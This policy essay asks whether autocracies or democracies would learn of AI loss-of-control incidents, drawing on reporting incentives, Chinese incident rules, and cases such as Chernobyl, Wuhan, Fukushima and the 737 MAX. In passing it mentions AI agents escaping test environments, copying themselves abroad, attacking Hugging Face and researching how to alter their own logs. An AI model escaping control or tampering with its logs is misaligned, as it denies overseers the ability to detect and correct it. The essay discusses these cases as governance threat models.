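An official who learns of a failure that nobody above him knows about can expect some penalty, R, such as a lost promotion, if he reports it. If he hides it, he faces a larger penalty, H, but only if somebody finds out, which happens with probability d. He does better by reporting only if d × H is greater than R.

An official might lose a promotion for reporting an AI failure, but face dismissal and a criminal charge if caught hiding it. If he rates the first harm as 2 and the second as 10, a 15% chance of discovery gives hiding an expected harm of 1.5, so he keeps quiet. At 25% the expected harm is 2.5, so he reports. The break-even chance is the harm from reporting divided by the harm from being caught, here 20%.

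By this reckoning, a harsher ruler doesn't necessarily hear less, since doubling both penalties leaves the break-even chance at 20%. He hears less if he punishes people for the failure itself, which raises R, or if he has closed the newspapers and courts that might have exposed a cover-up, which lowers d, and autocrats often do both.

Officials also have reasons to put off reporting a failure. Chinese local leaders usually move to a new post after a few years, so a problem that surfaces later may be their successor's. An official who has already kept quiet for a month can't report the problem without admitting the delay, and so risks being punished for hiding it. A runaway AI system might eventually make discovery certain, but by then a report would be of little use.

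### Five levels and three ways round them

A warning from a Chinese AI laboratory would have to get past several people who could each choose to withhold it. It would go from an engineer to a manager, an executive, the provincial regulator, the national regulator, and finally the leadership. If each of the five people before the leadership passes the warning on with probability 0.7, it has a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of arriving, even though each person is more likely than not to report it.

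Suppose the news could also reach the leadership through three outside channels, perhaps a journalist, a former employee and a foreign victim, each with an independent 30% chance of success. The chance that all three fail is 0.7 cubed, or 34%. The official chain fails 83% of the time, so there is a 29% chance that nothing gets through and a 71% chance that the leadership hears. The outside channels alone would succeed 66% of the time. Reforming the officials would achieve less, since the official chain alone would succeed 59% of the time even if each of the five officials had a 90% chance of passing the news on.

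These numbers are invented, and the 71% result depends on the outside channels being independent. If there is an even chance that a single censorship order silences all three, the result falls to 44%. The Party can give such an order to Chinese newspapers and websites, but not to a foreign company whose servers an agent has broken into. Officials at each level may also soften a real warning a little, so the leadership may hear promptly about a "software fault" and still not know that anything dangerous happened.

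### What falsified records show

The deadliest example of false reporting is the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign to transform Chinese farming and industry in a few years. In 1958 local officials competed to announce record harvests. One county in Guangxi claimed about 65 tonnes of rice from a fifteenth of a hectare, hundreds of times a normal yield. The government reported a national grain harvest of 375 million tonnes that year, but the real harvest was about 200 million. In 1959 the harvest fell to about 170 million tonnes, and the state, still relying partly on inflated figures, took around 67 million. Most estimates of deaths in the famine that followed range from 15 to 45 million.

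Mao knew that some of the reporting was false, and in April 1959 he wrote to officials that pressure from above had produced many of the lies. But in July his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the campaign in a private letter, and Mao had the letter printed, dismissed him and began a purge that reached millions of Party members. The penalty for honest reporting rose sharply just when the leadership most needed the truth. James Kung and Shuo Chen found in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (2011) that officials' ambitions made things worse. Provinces led by alternate members of the Party's Central Committee, who could still hope for promotion to full membership, took more grain from farmers than provinces led by full members.

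Luis Martinez's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022) compares countries' official growth figures with satellite measurements of their brightness at night, which governments can't easily fake. The same increase in light goes with a larger increase in reported GDP in autocracies than in democracies, even after he allows for other differences between the countries. He estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%, so they would report true growth of 4% as 5.4%. In an earlier version, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2017), he found a larger gap when governments had more reason to exaggerate, such as in years of low growth or before elections.

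Lying about growth isn't confined to autocracies. Ho Fai Chan and co-authors used the same satellite method on democracies and found that overstated growth came before gains in the government's popularity. Martinez's figures also can't distinguish officials who deceive their rulers from rulers who deceive everyone else. A president who publishes an inflated growth rate may know the real one. The Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the research describes a clearer case, in which Stalin's government executed officials because it disliked the results of their 1937 census. Stalin had received the truth, but whoever ran the next census knew that reporting it could get them killed.

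The closest parallel to AI comes from a study of safety targets in China. From 2004, the central government gave each province a yearly limit on accidental deaths in categories such as traffic and mining, and officials who exceeded a limit harmed their chances of promotion. In *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (2017), Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang found that reported deaths bunched just under the limits and dropped off sharply above them. They took this as a sign of manipulation, because real accidents would not stop at an official limit. The targets may still have saved lives. Reported deaths fell further in provinces that also gave city officials safety incentives, although some of that decline could be false reporting.

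Officials could evidently keep some deaths out of the figures, even though a death leaves a body and a family. An AI agent that briefly escapes its test environment may leave only a log file, so its escape should be easier to hide. But officials have less reason to falsify the number of escapes, because Beijing has set no numerical target for it and nobody uses it to judge them. A future law that ranked provinces or companies by their AI incidents could give them more reason.

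### How rulers try to find out

Chinese leaders know that officials mislead them, and they have set up several ways to get information without relying on those officials. One is the system of state petition offices, which exist at every level up to the capital and where anyone can take a grievance. For years, however, local officials lost standing when their residents petitioned in Beijing, so many paid men to intercept the petitioners. The Chinese scholar Yu Jianrong surveyed about 2,000 petitioners in 2004 and found that only three had had their problems resolved.

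Officials can abuse newer tools in the same way. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes a case from Henan province in 2022, when customers of several rural banks lost access to their savings. Local officials reportedly stopped them from travelling to protest by turning their pandemic health codes red, which barred them from public transport. This became public because the depositors complained online, and the authorities later punished several officials.

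Internal bulletins are another channel. Reporters at Xinhua, the state news agency, write confidential reports for senior officials on subjects they can't cover in public. These bulletins depend on reporters who know how to investigate, and researchers at Sun Yat-sen University counted only 175 investigative journalists in China in 2017, about half as many as in 2011.

The government also tolerates some criticism. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts showed in a 2013 study of millions of social media posts that Chinese censors let many posts attacking officials stand but removed those that might bring people onto the streets. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) explains this as a compromise that keeps the internet useful to the central government for monitoring without helping opponents organise. Governments also run opinion polls that only officials may read.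 These methods can reveal bad roads, corrupt mayors and unpaid wages, but they would do little for AI safety because ordinary citizens can't see what an AI agent does inside a laboratory.

Automatic measurement has the best record. Chinese cities used to report their own air pollution, and some officials falsified the readings. In 2013 and 2014 the central government installed monitors that send data directly to Beijing. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (2022), by Michael Greenstone, Guojun He and colleagues, found that reported levels of fine dust rose by about 35% as soon as the automatic monitors came on, while satellite images showed no matching change in the air. The monitors still need protection from tampering. Officials in Xi'an later went to prison for stuffing cotton into the sensors.

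A similar system for AI would send records of what agents do directly from laboratories to a central regulator, bypassing several people in the reporting chain. Chinese companies would probably object less to the principle than American ones, since they already register their algorithms with the state. But no such system exists for loss of control, and regulators would need staff who could understand the records.

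### Who would see the failure, and whom they must tell

Researchers who run tests and engineers who maintain the servers are the most likely to notice a misbehaving agent. In an incident at OpenAI, the first sign of trouble was an overloaded server. A company that supplies the laboratory's computing power might also notice, and then someone outside the laboratory would know.

No Chinese rule specifically requires anyone to report an AI system that has escaped its operators' control. The nearest is the CAC's general regulation on cybersecurity incidents, in force since 1 November 2025. According to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025), all network operators in China, domestic and foreign, must report incidents that are at least "relatively large", such as a leak of more than a million people's personal information.

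China's rules set short deadlines for reporting cybersecurity incidents. CMS's *China Releases Administrative Measures for the Reporting of National Cybersecurity Incidents* reports that an ordinary company has four hours to tell its provincial regulator. An operator of critical infrastructure has one hour to tell the police and the authority responsible for protecting it. Both must file another report once the incident is over. Daily Security Review's *China Tightens Cyber Rules, Forcing One-Hour Reporting for Major Incidents* adds that the rules set a 30-minute limit for the most serious cases and penalties for delay or concealment. Companies must also include a duty to report in their contracts with security and maintenance suppliers, according to Bird & Bird's *New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures in China*.

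These rules raise the penalty for hiding an incident and, by involving suppliers, make discovery more likely. They also let regulators be lenient with a company that took reasonable precautions and reported on time, which lowers the penalty for reporting. The Chinese government may therefore hear about a visible disaster sooner than the American government, which relied on OpenAI to come forward about Hugging Face.

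The rules are much weaker on near misses, where early warning would be most useful. The agent in the invented case didn't steal personal data or shut down a service, so a company lawyer could reasonably argue that its escape falls below the reporting threshold and the four-hour deadline doesn't apply. Neither the 2025 guidelines on AI incidents nor the AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law fills this gap.

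Under China's 2023 rules on generative AI, a provider that finds illegal content in its chatbot's answers has to stop it, correct the model and inform the authorities. A Chinese company therefore has a clearer legal duty to report a forbidden political answer than to report an agent that copies itself.

Companies that go outside official channels risk punishment. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, free software used on servers worldwide, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains it, as security researchers normally do. China's industry ministry said the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry, and suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months. The punishment was mild, but companies learned from it to tell the state before telling foreigners. If a Chinese AI agent broke into an American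 company, managers at the Chinese company responsible would have the same reason to wait for permission before warning the victim. The incident channel that Xi and Trump agreed on in September would help only after officials in Beijing knew.

An individual engineer has less protection than the company. In 2019 China's cabinet told regulators to reward and strictly protect insiders who report serious violations, and workplace safety law has similar provisions. These protections help people who can point to a broken rule, but almost no rules cover loss of control. Colville found that many Chinese laboratories have no whistleblower policy. An employee who goes to the press instead may be accused of leaking commercial or state secrets. Many people still remember that police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a Wuhan doctor, after he warned colleagues about a new virus in 2019. American employees also risk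 their careers when they speak out, but they can usually find a newspaper that will print what they say.

AI companies have a reason not to report failures to the CAC, because it also decides whether they may offer their chatbots to the public. American aviation deals with this conflict of interest by letting pilots report their own mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA, which has no power over their licences. The aviation regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional errors reported this way. China has run a confidential aviation reporting system through a university since the 2000s. Gong Ke could have used it as his best example when he compared AI to civil aviation in December. A similar system for AI laboratories would cost little and would not require the Party to tolerate a free press.

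A few Chinese developers may be able to report a failure directly to the leadership. The founder of DeepSeek, Liang Wenfeng, attended meetings with the premier, Li Qiang, and with Xi in early 2025. Beijing could also send its own inspectors to every leading laboratory, since there are only about a dozen. But Liang's access helps only if his staff tell him about a failure and he is willing to report it to the people whose favour his company depends on. The local government may not report it either, because a city that has become famous for its AI company has its own reasons to treat a failure as minor.

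### Whether AI could tell the ruler what officials won't

An autocrat who distrusts his officials might hope to replace them with AI. Harari argued in 2018 that machine learning could turn the concentration of information, long a weakness of dictatorships, into a strength. The political scientist Henry Farrell disagrees in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023). He argues that officials whose careers depend on a statistic will distort it, and that a program that learns from distorted data will repeat the distortion.

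Eddie Yang tested a version of this argument on Chinese censorship in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. A censorship program learns from examples of what people write. When people fear punishment, they stop writing the things the program most needs to recognise, so repression reduces the supply of useful examples. In *How We Express Ourselves Freely* (2022), a survey of Chinese social media users, 90.4% of 523 respondents admitted to censoring themselves at least a little. Their reasons ranged from keeping a post online to avoiding a police summons.

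Farrell describes an experiment in which Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese site similar to Twitter, and used a real Chinese company's model to score how politically sensitive they were. Programs that learned under heavier repression were less accurate, and their accuracy fell most during political crises, when people began to say what they really thought. Adding more posts from China barely helped, but adding uncensored Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved the results considerably, so Chinese censors benefit from free speech elsewhere.

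The size of that benefit is disputed. Nathan Law argues in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026) that foreign data only partly fills the gap, because people inside China use coded words, puns and allusions that rarely appear abroad. Law is a Hong Kong democracy activist and wants this to be true, but he also points out that platforms still need human censors for ambiguous posts, which supports his argument.

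Censorship also distorts AI built for other purposes. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) compared programs that had learned the meanings of words from either Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopedia, or Chinese Wikipedia. The two sets associated very different adjectives with democracy, freedom and events in Chinese history. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found state-controlled media in the training data of chatbots. According to UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say*, chatbots gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English, and similar patterns appeared across 37 countries. A leader who asked a Chinese chatbot whether the public was worried about AI would therefore get an answer that partly reflected his own propaganda.

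None of these experiments used records of AI accidents, and Yang's result applies only partly to such records. If a regulator trained a program on past incident reports to predict which laboratories were dangerous, the program would learn from what the laboratories had chosen to admit, and the most secretive ones might look safest. Logs of what an agent does are better data because they don't depend on people who may fear the police. But logs can be unreliable too, since some of OpenAI's agents researched ways to alter their own during the Hugging Face attack.

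Better data would not eliminate false alarms. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe a system that scans a million people to find ten real threats. If it is 99% accurate, it finds nearly all ten but also flags about 10,000 innocent people. A program that looks for dangerous behaviour in a million agent runs, with the same accuracy and equally rare threats, would have the same problem in any country, and roughly one alert in a thousand would be real. Somebody then has to decide which alerts to report to the boss. A manager who expects blame for raising a false alarm will set the program to flag fewer runs, and the leadership will see a reassuringly low count generated by a machine.

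## How authoritarian and democratic states handled past disasters

Governments have also received late or false reports about reactors, epidemics and aircraft. For each disaster, the relevant questions are whether anyone knew of the danger beforehand, whether they kept it from the people who needed to know, and how fast the state acted once it knew. A handful of cases can show where warnings stalled, but finding out which kind of state loses fewer people overall would take death rates from many countries.

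### The known flaw at Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 a reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test. Soviet experts blamed the operators almost entirely, and safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency at first accepted this. The advisers corrected their account in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) and put much more weight on the reactor's design.

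The reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet type that uses water for cooling and graphite to sustain the chain reaction. Operators control the power with rods that absorb neutrons, so pushing the rods in normally slows the reaction. The design had two dangerous features:

- When more of the cooling water turned to steam, the reaction could speed up and make still more steam.
- Each rod had a length of graphite attached below it. When operators pushed in a fully raised rod, the graphite first displaced water at the bottom of the core. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so for a few seconds the rod could raise the power there.

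An emergency shutdown pushed in all the rods at once, which took 18 seconds. Later calculations showed that with the equivalent of only seven rods left in the core, a shutdown would speed up the reaction for the first eight seconds.

The first serious warning was an accident in November 1975 at a reactor near Leningrad of the same type as Chernobyl's. According to *The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)* (Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina, 2024), an operator taking a turbine out of service disconnected the wrong generator, and the reactor shut down automatically. After the operators restarted it, a local surge in power damaged the fuel. A special commission investigated, but the IAEA's advisers found that the industry made very limited changes and that Chernobyl's operators never learned what had caused the accident. One Chernobyl engineer was on a training placement at Leningrad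 that year, so knowledge of the accident probably did reach Chernobyl informally.

In an underlined passage of a May 1983 report, a KGB officer also said that the Leningrad, Kursk and Chernobyl plants were the most dangerous in the country because adding a protective shell to their reactors was impractical (Samoylov, 1983).

Engineers measured the rod flaw at the end of 1983, while starting up two new RBMK reactors, one at Ignalina in Lithuania and the other Chernobyl's Unit 4, which later exploded. The project's scientific manager called the effect extremely dangerous, and engineers proposed new rods and a limit on how many of the old ones operators could raise fully. In 1984 the chief designers told every RBMK plant that they intended to set such a limit, but they never did. The IAEA advisers attributed this to a widespread belief that the conditions in which the flaw mattered would never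 occur.

Chernobyl's operators were required to keep at least 15 rods' worth of absorber in the core. They thought the rule was there to help them spread the power evenly, because nobody had told them that the emergency shutdown might fail with less. The instruments that showed the figure were 50 metres from the control desk, and the computer took 10 to 15 minutes to update it. During the test, the power fell almost to nothing and the operators raised most of the rods to restore it, leaving the equivalent of six to eight. At 1.23 a.m. one of them pressed the emergency button, and the reactor exploded seconds later. The advisers can't be certain what started the surge, but they think the rods were probably decisive. They still think the operators also made serious mistakes.

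Much of this account comes from a Soviet commission whose chairman, Nikolai Shteynberg, had been Chernobyl's chief engineer after the accident, so he had some reason to favour the plant's staff over the designers. But people on the designers' side also admitted a good deal in private. Valery Legasov, whose institute had advised on the design, told a secret Politburo meeting that specialists had known about the reactor's weak spot for 15 years, according to the National Security Archive's *CC CPSU Politburo Session, July 3, 1986* (1986).

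Secrecy explains only part of this failure. The government kept the Leningrad accident secret, but the designers had told the plants about the rod flaw in writing, and nobody followed up. According to Chornobyl NPP's *Reasons and scale of the accident*, the industry had plans to upgrade the reactors but carried them out slowly or not at all. Managers cared more about producing electricity, and any fix would have reduced output.

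### Three days in April

The first reports about Chernobyl to reach Moscow were wrong. The National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019), a collection of declassified documents, includes a diary entry in which a Politburo member recorded that the plant's director had said the fire was out and the reactor undamaged. In an urgent dispatch included in the Wilson Center's *List of Reports about the Chernobyl Atomic Energy Station* (1986), the energy ministry passed on the health ministry's view that nobody needed to evacuate.

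Some of this was probably honest error, since most of the available radiation meters couldn't measure such high levels. But Vladimir Gubarev, the science editor of *Pravda*, later told the Central Committee that the radiation in Pripyat, the plant's town, had been obvious within an hour, and that local officials could do nothing without orders from Moscow.

The Soviet government acted fairly quickly once its own people were at Chernobyl. A government commission flew in on the day of the explosion and found the situation much worse than reports had suggested. Buses evacuated about 40,000 of Pripyat's 45,000 residents on the afternoon of 27 April, roughly 36 hours after the explosion. Meanwhile, Swedish experts had detected radioactive dust 900 miles from the plant and worked out most of what had happened, according to *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020).

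The Politburo discussed what to tell the public about Chernobyl on 28 April. According to the minutes, in the National Security Archive's *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo, April 28, 1986* (1986), the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, asked for a quick statement, and most of his colleagues agreed. Andrei Gromyko wanted wording that wouldn't cause panic. Anatoly Dobrynin, a former ambassador to Washington, pointed out that the Americans would notice the radioactive cloud anyway. That evening, almost three days after the explosion, state television read out a few sentences about the accident.

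The state then mobilised on a huge scale, with 22,500 soldiers working on the clean-up by the end of 1986. But on 8 May the health ministry raised the permitted radiation dose tenfold. The Los Angeles Times (1992), drawing on the newspaper *Izvestia*'s analysis of declassified files, reported that this was meant to reduce the number of people doctors would have to examine and treat.

### What the Soviet leaders knew and what they admitted

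By July the leadership had been properly briefed. In the National Security Archive's *CC CPSU Politburo Session July 3 1986* (1986), Boris Shcherbina, who led the government's inquiry, blames the operators first but also tells the Politburo that RBMK reactors are potentially dangerous. He says the control rods could speed up the reaction when they first entered the core. He reports that Soviet nuclear plants had 1,042 emergency shutdowns in five years, and that the energy ministry's leaders had not discussed safety since 1983. Efim Slavsky, the minister whose department had produced the reactor, replies that it is "durable" and "good".

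The public account later that month was narrower, with the Los Angeles Times (1986) reporting that the Politburo blamed a badly prepared and poorly supervised experiment. Soviet experts were more open at a meeting in Vienna in August. The Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* describes their plans to lengthen the control rods and make the reactors less sensitive to steam. But they did not say that inserting the existing rods could raise the power, although Shcherbina had told the Politburo this seven weeks earlier.

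Soviet experts first acknowledged this in autumn 1987, after Western analysts had suggested it. By then a Soviet court had sentenced the plant's director and two of its engineers to ten years in a labour camp, but no designer stood trial.

After the Chernobyl accident, the Soviet Union repaired its other RBMK reactors faster than it told the truth about what had happened. Engineers added absorbers, redesigned the rods and built a shutdown system that works in 2.5 seconds. They had proposed several of these changes before the accident. The industry was able to fix the flaws once the leadership wanted them fixed, so what it had lacked earlier was the will, not the ability.

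### Sverdlovsk, SARS and Wuhan

The Soviet government kept an earlier disaster secret for much longer. In April 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, released anthrax spores into the air, and at least 66 people died. The Soviet Union had joined a treaty banning biological weapons, so it couldn't explain the outbreak without admitting it was breaking the treaty. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. The doctors who treated the first patients didn't know the patients had inhaled spores. Health officials began vaccinating people within about two weeks but still blamed the meat.

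It isn't clear whether anyone at the laboratory had warned of a leak. Boris Yeltsin, the Party's regional chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, admitted as president of Russia in 1992 that the military was responsible. Two years later the American biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues showed that most victims had been in a narrow strip of the city downwind of the laboratory.

China's response to SARS, a deadly respiratory disease, shows how quickly an autocracy can reverse itself. The first cases appeared in the southern province of Guangdong in November 2002. In January the province classified a report on the disease as top secret, so it reached hospitals late and few doctors saw it. Guangdong told the public in February, but officials in Beijing then hid cases in the capital's military hospitals. In April Jiang Yanyong, a retired army surgeon, wrote to the media with the real case numbers.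 On 20 April the government dismissed the health minister and Beijing's mayor, and raised the city's official count from 37 cases to 339. It then built a hospital in about a week, and the World Health Organization declared the epidemic over in July.

After SARS, China built a computer system that let hospitals report unusual infections directly to Beijing. It was meant to keep local officials from withholding information about epidemics, as automatic monitors later did for air pollution. But the system relied on doctors to enter the cases, and when a new pneumonia appeared in Wuhan in December 2019, local officials told hospitals to get approval before reporting cases.

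People often blame Wuhan's officials for everything that followed, but the central government was responsible for part of the delay:

- Wuhan announced 27 cases on 31 December and said there was no clear evidence that the disease spread between people. Its police reprimanded doctors who had warned colleagues, and the city reported no new cases for almost two weeks in January.
- On 3 January the National Health Commission in Beijing told laboratories not to publish anything about the virus without permission. When a Shanghai team released its genome on 11 January, the authorities closed the laboratory the next day for "rectification".
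- On 14 January the head of the commission told provincial officials in a private teleconference that this was the most severe challenge since SARS. According to an Associated Press investigation, the government took six more days to tell the public that the virus was spreading between people.

Wuhan's mayor, Zhou Xianwang, said on state television that he could only release information with authorisation from above. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the teleconference suggests he had a point. The local concealment lasted about two weeks, and the central delay added about one more. Beijing closed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million people, on 23 January, three days after the public warning. It replaced the province's and the city's Party leaders in February, which punished the local part of the failure and left the central part alone. (The zero-COVID policy that followed was a central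 decision of a different kind.)

### Fukushima and the 737 MAX

Democracies have also ignored and hidden warnings. In 2002 the Japanese power company TEPCO admitted that it had falsified safety records at its nuclear plants for years. An inspector had reported this to the regulator in 2000, and the regulator had given his name to the company.

In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could strike its Fukushima Daiichi plant, which stood about 10 metres above the sea. Managers asked for further study and built no new defences. The company gave its regulator the estimate on 7 March 2011. Four days later, a tsunami of about that height flooded the plant and cut off its power, and three reactors melted down.

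After the Fukushima nuclear accident, Japan's parliament set up an independent commission, led by the doctor Kiyoshi Kurokawa, with legal power to demand documents. It interviewed more than a thousand people, held its hearings in public and reported in July 2012. It called the accident "profoundly manmade" and blamed collusion between the plant's operator (TEPCO), the regulators and the government. It also found that TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami could cut off all the plant's power.

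Japanese authorities ordered the first evacuation within six hours of the tsunami, compared with 36 hours after the explosion at Chernobyl. But the commission found that only a fifth of people in the plant's host town knew about the accident when the government told those within three kilometres to leave. Officials didn't release forecasts of where the radiation would drift, so some families fled into more contaminated areas. TEPCO avoided the word "meltdown" for two months, and admitted in 2016 that its president had told staff not to use it.

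The American company Boeing kept a dangerous software system secret from the pilots who flew its 737 MAX. The system, MCAS, pushed the plane's nose down when a single sensor showed it was too high. In 2016 Boeing persuaded the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, which helped airlines avoid expensive simulator training. In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on an Indonesian airliner, which crashed, killing 189 people.

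The FAA's analysts then estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency advised pilots but let the planes keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019 a second plane crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people.

China grounded the 737 MAX the day after the Ethiopian Airlines crash of 10 March 2019, before any other major aviation power. The United States waited until 13 March, when most other countries had already acted. China's response is evidence that its regulators can stop a dangerous machine quickly, but this was a fairly easy decision because the aircraft was American and the two countries were in a trade war.

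### What differed between the two kinds of state

In three of these cases, engineers had known of a specific fault in a machine or its defences, which allows a fairly direct comparison of how long it took the people at risk to learn of it.

| Accident | What insiders knew | Hidden before the accident | Hidden after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl | Inserting the rods could raise the power | Over 2 years | About 17 months |
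| Fukushima | A tsunami could reach 15.7 metres | About 3 years | About 5 months |
| 737 MAX | Software could push the nose down | Over 2 years | 12 days |

Before the accidents, the two democracies did no better than the Soviet Union. Engineers knew about the problem, managers put off an expensive fix, and regulators were too close to the industry to force one. The countries differed in how information came out afterwards. Boeing had to give pilots an explanation within two weeks because they asked for one, and a congressional committee later published the company's internal messages. In the Soviet Union and in Wuhan, the government that had hidden information also ran the inquiry and decided what to publish. In June 2025, advisers to the World Health Organization were still asking China for data on the earliest COVID-19 patients.

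Two nuclear accidents may be a better guide to AI, because each gave people a chance to learn from a failure that killed nobody at the time. One happened at Leningrad in 1975, and the other at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted down in March 1979. After Three Mile Island, President Jimmy Carter appointed an outside commission, which published its report in seven months, and American power companies set up an institute to share lessons from one another's mistakes. The Soviet industry kept the Leningrad findings largely to itself and, according to the IAEA, didn't act on the lessons of Three Mile Island.

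But the American commission also found that the industry had missed an earlier warning. In 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and operators wrongly cut back the emergency cooling, as operators at Three Mile Island later did. An engineer at the company that built both reactors urged it to send its customers new instructions, but it had not done so by the time of the accident. The American industry learned from an accident that frightened the whole country after ignoring a near miss that hardly anyone outside had noticed.

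### Which lessons apply to AI

The control rod flaw at Chernobyl is the most useful parallel for AI. Operators relied on an emergency shutdown that specialists knew could fail in unusual conditions, but the specialists assumed those conditions wouldn't arise. An AI developer could make the same mistake by testing its shutdown procedure only on an agent that stays on the company's own servers. That test wouldn't cover the agent in the invented story, which has copies on rented machines abroad.

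The usual pressures also apply to AI. Pausing training delays a product, just as pausing reactors to install new control rods would have reduced the electricity supply. A near miss inside an AI laboratory, such as an agent briefly getting out of its test environment, resembles Davis-Besse more than Three Mile Island because the public doesn't see it. If these cases are a guide, a democracy would handle such a warning little or no better than an autocracy unless someone made it public.

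Outsiders could detect past disasters more easily than they might detect a problem with AI. Wind carried Chernobyl's radioactive dust to Sweden, outbreaks sent sick people to hospitals, and nobody could hide a crashed airliner. Even the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak left a pattern of deaths across the city that scientists could map 15 years later. A misbehaving AI system may leave no trace outside its developer's logs unless it attacks someone else.

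The biggest difference between these disasters and a permanent loss of control over AI is that people could try again after every one of them. Chernobyl's other reactors ran again with safer control rods, the last of them until 2000. The 737 MAX went back into service. Even after COVID-19 killed millions of people, governments could change their policies. Democracies' clearest advantage in these cases was finding out the truth afterwards and acting on it, which would not help if people permanently lost control of an AI system.

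That advantage would still matter a lot if smaller failures come first, as they have so far. Nobody can be sure that the next failure will also be small, and people who expect AI to improve very quickly think there may be few warnings before a fatal failure. They should put more weight on what a state does before an accident, where the democracies in these cases have a weak record.

Both kinds of state would also find it hard to respond quickly. Japan could order an evacuation within hours because everyone knew which plant was in trouble. No government could have ordered OpenAI to stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face until the company had worked out that they were its own.

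## What the statistics say about regime type and catastrophes

Researchers have compared death tolls from catastrophes, mainly famines, natural disasters and COVID-19, under different kinds of government in dozens of countries. Autocracies could do worse than democracies by having more catastrophes or by losing more people in each one. The type of government doesn't affect how often earthquakes happen, so only their death tolls can differ. Famines can differ in both frequency and death toll, because a government can cause one by seizing grain or prevent one by distributing it.

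### How an average can mislead

Poverty, false reporting and wide differences among autocracies can all distort these comparisons, as an invented example shows.

Disasters kill more people in poor countries. The *Report on human cost of natural disasters*, which uses the EM-DAT disaster database, gives an average of 332 deaths per disaster in low-income countries and 105 in high-income ones. Suppose income explains that whole gap and regime type makes no difference. If 80 of 100 autocracies are low-income and the rest high-income, while only 20 of 100 democracies are low-income, the autocracies will average 287 deaths per disaster and the democracies 150. A researcher who ignored income would conclude that autocracy nearly doubles the death toll.

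If the autocracies reported only half of their deaths, their official average would fall to about 143. They would then look slightly safer than the democracies, even though the actual number of deaths had not changed.

An average can also be a poor guide to individual countries. Ten autocracies would average 287 deaths if nine of them lost 50 people each and the tenth lost 2,420. Those nine would have done better than the average democracy, even though the autocracies' average would be almost twice as high. Someone worried about the worst case would care mainly about the tenth country.

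Researchers can adjust for income by comparing countries that are about equally rich. This works less well when there are few rich autocracies to compare. And if democracy helps countries become richer, the adjustment hides part of democracy's benefit.

### Famine

The economist Amartya Sen made the best-known claim about regime type and disaster in his 1999 book *Development as Freedom*. Our World in Data's *Famines* (2013) quotes it as "there has never been a famine in a functioning multiparty democracy". Sen argues that a free press reports hunger early and that a government that ignores it will lose the next election. He thinks a government that wants to prevent famine can easily do so, for example by providing cheap food or temporary jobs.

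The most detailed test is Plümper and Neumayer's *Famine Mortality, Rational Political Inactivity, and International Food Aid* (2007), which covers 130 countries outside the rich world from 1972 to 2000. It counts 35 deadly famines, nine in democracies and 26 in autocracies. Slightly less than a third of the countries were democratic. Very roughly, a democracy had a deadly famine in 1.2% of years and an autocracy in 1.7%, a small difference given so few cases.

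The difference in deaths per famine looks larger, but it depends heavily on one famine. Famines killed an average of 82,000 people in autocracies and 43,000 in democracies, and the 1974 famine in Bangladesh accounts for an estimated 1.5 million of the autocracies' total of about 2.1 million deaths. Without the deadliest famine in each group, the averages fall to about 25,000 and 17,000.

Plümper and Neumayer used a statistical model that adjusts for income, population, civil war and food aid, instead of relying on these raw averages. Each extra point on Freedom House's seven-point scale of political rights was associated with about half as many deaths. The association was weaker with another common measure of democracy, and in a simpler version of the model it fell just short of statistical significance.

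Their explanation is that an autocrat can stay in power by protecting a small elite, whereas an elected government needs policies that reach many more people. Food aid therefore saved more lives in democracies. They estimate that an autocracy did as much as a democracy only when hunger affected about four times as large a share of its population.

Famine deaths are hard to count. Plümper and Neumayer's study leaves out North Korea's 1990s famine for lack of data, although including it would probably have made autocracies look worse. To test the effect of errors, they ran their model 1,000 times, each time randomly changing about 15% of the death tolls by up to half. The results held, but real errors can be much larger. Our World in Data notes that high and low estimates for North Korea differ by millions of deaths.

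The World Peace Foundation, a research group at Tufts University, analyzed 22 famines in Africa since independence. Thirteen happened in autocracies without meaningful elections, eight in autocracies with unfree elections, one in an electoral democracy (Nigeria in 2016) and none in a liberal democracy. But autocrats governed most of Africa for most of that time, so most of the famines would probably have happened under autocracies even if regime type made no difference. Chance alone would put at least 21 of the 22 there about one time in 20 if autocrats governed for 80% of the country-years, and one time in three if they governed for 90%. Seventeen of the famines also came during armed conflicts, which can destroy food supplies under any government.

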